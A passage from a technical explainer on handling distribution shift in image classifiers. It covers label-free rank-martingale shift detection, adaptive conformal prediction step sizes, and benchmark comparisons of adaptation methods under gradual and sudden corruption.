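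Their test needs labels, but these can arrive late or cover only some of the images. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, September 2026) presents a test that needs no labels, because it looks for a change in any single number computed for each image, such as entropy. It compares each new value with a fixed reference set of n values from before deployment. The reference values divide the number line into n + 1 intervals, and each new value falls into one of them.

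If nothing has changed, the chances of the slots follow from a counting argument. Before image t arrives, there are n + t − 1 earlier values, and the new one is equally likely to land in any of the n + t gaps around them. A slot that already holds N earlier images contains N + 1 of those gaps, so

chance of the slot = (1 + N) / (n + t).

With three reference values, there are four slots, and the first image has a 1/4 chance of landing in each. If it lands in the top slot, the second image has a 2/5 chance of landing there too and a 1/5 chance of landing in each of the others.

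The test then tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on the next slot. After each image, the wealth is multiplied by the share bet on the slot that came up, divided by that slot's chance. A gambler who expects entropy to rise might put 0.7 on the top slot and 0.1 on each of the others. A hit then multiplies the wealth by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and a miss by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. While nothing changes, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. A process with this property is called a martingale. The wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

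The betting rule affects only how soon the test detects a real change. Kuang and Xia use one rule for values that move up or down and another for values that spread out or bunch together, and they adjust the bet sizes based on past results. In simulations from an earlier study, the first rule reached 80% detection sooner than the closest existing method in every setting. The second rule detected symmetric changes that the existing method almost never did.

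Many older tests add each new image to the reference set. After a change, the set fills with changed images, and later ones stop looking unusual. A fixed set mostly avoids this, though the probability of each slot still adapts to the images that have arrived. If the change was present from the first image, the expected gain per bet shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), where n is the number of reference images and t is the position of the new image in the sequence. With 1,000 reference images, the gain halves after about 1,000 new ones, so detecting a drift that develops over months requires a large reference set.

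A test on entropy will also raise an alarm for a harmless smear on the lens, and it will miss any change that lowers accuracy without changing entropy. It works well alongside a test on labels. When the entropy test raises an alarm, someone can label a few hundred randomly chosen recent images, and a test on those labels can show whether the change did harm.

### Prediction sets that adjust as images arrive

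Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, tries to keep coverage on target under a shift by moving the threshold after every image. It keeps a level, which starts at the target miss rate of 0.10. The threshold is the score that this share of the clean calibration images exceeds, so a level of 0.10 means the 90th percentile and 0.02 means the 98th. After each image,

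new level = old level + γ · (0.10 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set lacked the right class and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The level holds steady when one set in ten misses. Once it drops to 0, the set contains every class and can't miss.

Suppose a corruption raises the miss rate at a level of 0.10 to 40%, and the level must fall to 0.02 to bring the miss rate back to 10%, with the miss rate changing linearly between the two levels. Over many images, the rule lowers the level by a total of γ times the number of misses beyond 10% of the images. The level must fall by 0.08, so the adjustment takes 0.08/γ extra misses, whether the corruption comes on slowly or all at once.

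| | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra misses in total | 80 | 8 |
| Corruption spreads over 30,000 images: average coverage | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Corruption arrives at once: coverage in the first 100 images | 65% | 82% |
| Corruption arrives at once: images until coverage is back to 89% | about 900 | about 90 |
| Typical wandering of the level on clean images | ±0.007 | ±0.021 |

During slow drift, the 80 extra misses are spread so thinly over 30,000 images that they are hard to notice, and the small step has the advantage of keeping the level steady. After a jump, the same number of misses falls within a few hundred images. A larger step reacts sooner, but it needlessly keeps changing the size of the sets on clean images. Average coverage over a long stream hardly shows any of this, so the moving window is necessary.

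*Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on streams of randomly chosen ImageNet-C corruptions. Severity climbs from 1 to 5 and goes back down in the gradual stream, and alternates between 1 and 5 in the sudden one. FACI extends adaptive conformal inference by running several step sizes at once and favouring those that have recently done well. The "worst gap" is the largest difference from 90% coverage in any 128 consecutive images.

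| Method | Needs labels | Gradual: coverage | Gradual: classes per set | Gradual: worst gap | Sudden: coverage | Sudden: classes per set | Sudden: worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | No | 59% | 3.1 | 0.70 | 59% | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| FACI | Yes | 90% | 101 | 0.07 | 90% | 142 | 0.09 |
| Entropy scaling | No | 84% | 36.6 | 0.35 | 82% | 37.5 | 0.38 |
| Entropy scaling and adaptation | No | 88% | 22.4 | 0.20 | 86% | 23.1 | 0.28 |

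The fixed threshold averaged 59% coverage, and in its worst stretch only about 20% of the sets contained the right class. FACI maintained 90% coverage in both streams. Its largest deviations from 90% are no larger than chance would produce, since observed coverage in a window of 128 images has a standard error of 2.7 points when true coverage is 90%, and the worst of many windows will be about three standard errors off. To maintain this coverage, FACI needed sets of more than 100 classes, and larger ones when the changes were sudden.

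The last two rows are Kasa and colleagues' methods, which use entropy instead of labels. Both take the 90th percentile of the entropy over the test images and square it. If the result is above 1, they multiply every class probability by it. For example, if the percentile is 2, the factor is 4, and a class that needed a probability of 0.15 to enter the set now needs only 0.0375. The second method also adapts the network with ETA. Its coverage came within 2 points of the target under gradual change and within 4 under sudden change, with much smaller sets than FACI's. In its worst stretches, coverage fell to 70% under gradual change and 62% under sudden change. The speed of change may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two streams also contain different mixtures of severities.

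The entropy methods work only when entropy rises with the damage the shift causes. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, the fixed threshold covered 3% of the images and the better entropy method covered only 30%.

### A method trained on slow drift meets a jump

Some adaptive methods learn in advance how conditions usually change. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* describes a method that compresses the adjustments a network may need into a few hundred numbers. At each step it predicts their next values, then corrects the prediction with a few labelled images. It learns the compression and the prediction rule beforehand, from streams in which mixtures of corruptions change gradually. Its predictions should therefore be wrong after a sudden change, at least for a while.

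To find out how long this lasts, the researchers ran the abrupt CIFAR-10-C test from the first section, which used pixelation, contrast, zoom blur, fog and JPEG compression. The two versions differ in how they turn the compressed numbers back into network weights.

| Version | Error right after the shift | After 10 updates | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46.0% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 19.4% |
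| Nonlinear | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% |

Both versions removed about 58% of the initial error in 40 updates, with roughly 70% to 80% of that improvement in the first ten. Training on slow drift evidently didn't stop the method from adapting to a sudden shift. But each update had 15 labelled images available, so the 40 updates could use up to 600 labels per shift, which a traffic camera or a hospital would rarely have within minutes of a change. The paper lists abrupt shifts as a limitation and suggests adding a change detector or a reset. It reports no abrupt-shift results for other methods or for a version trained on sudden changes, so it is unclear how much training only on gradual drift hurt performance. The abrupt test also measures only errors, and a network that recovers its accuracy in 40 updates may need longer before its confidence can be trusted again.
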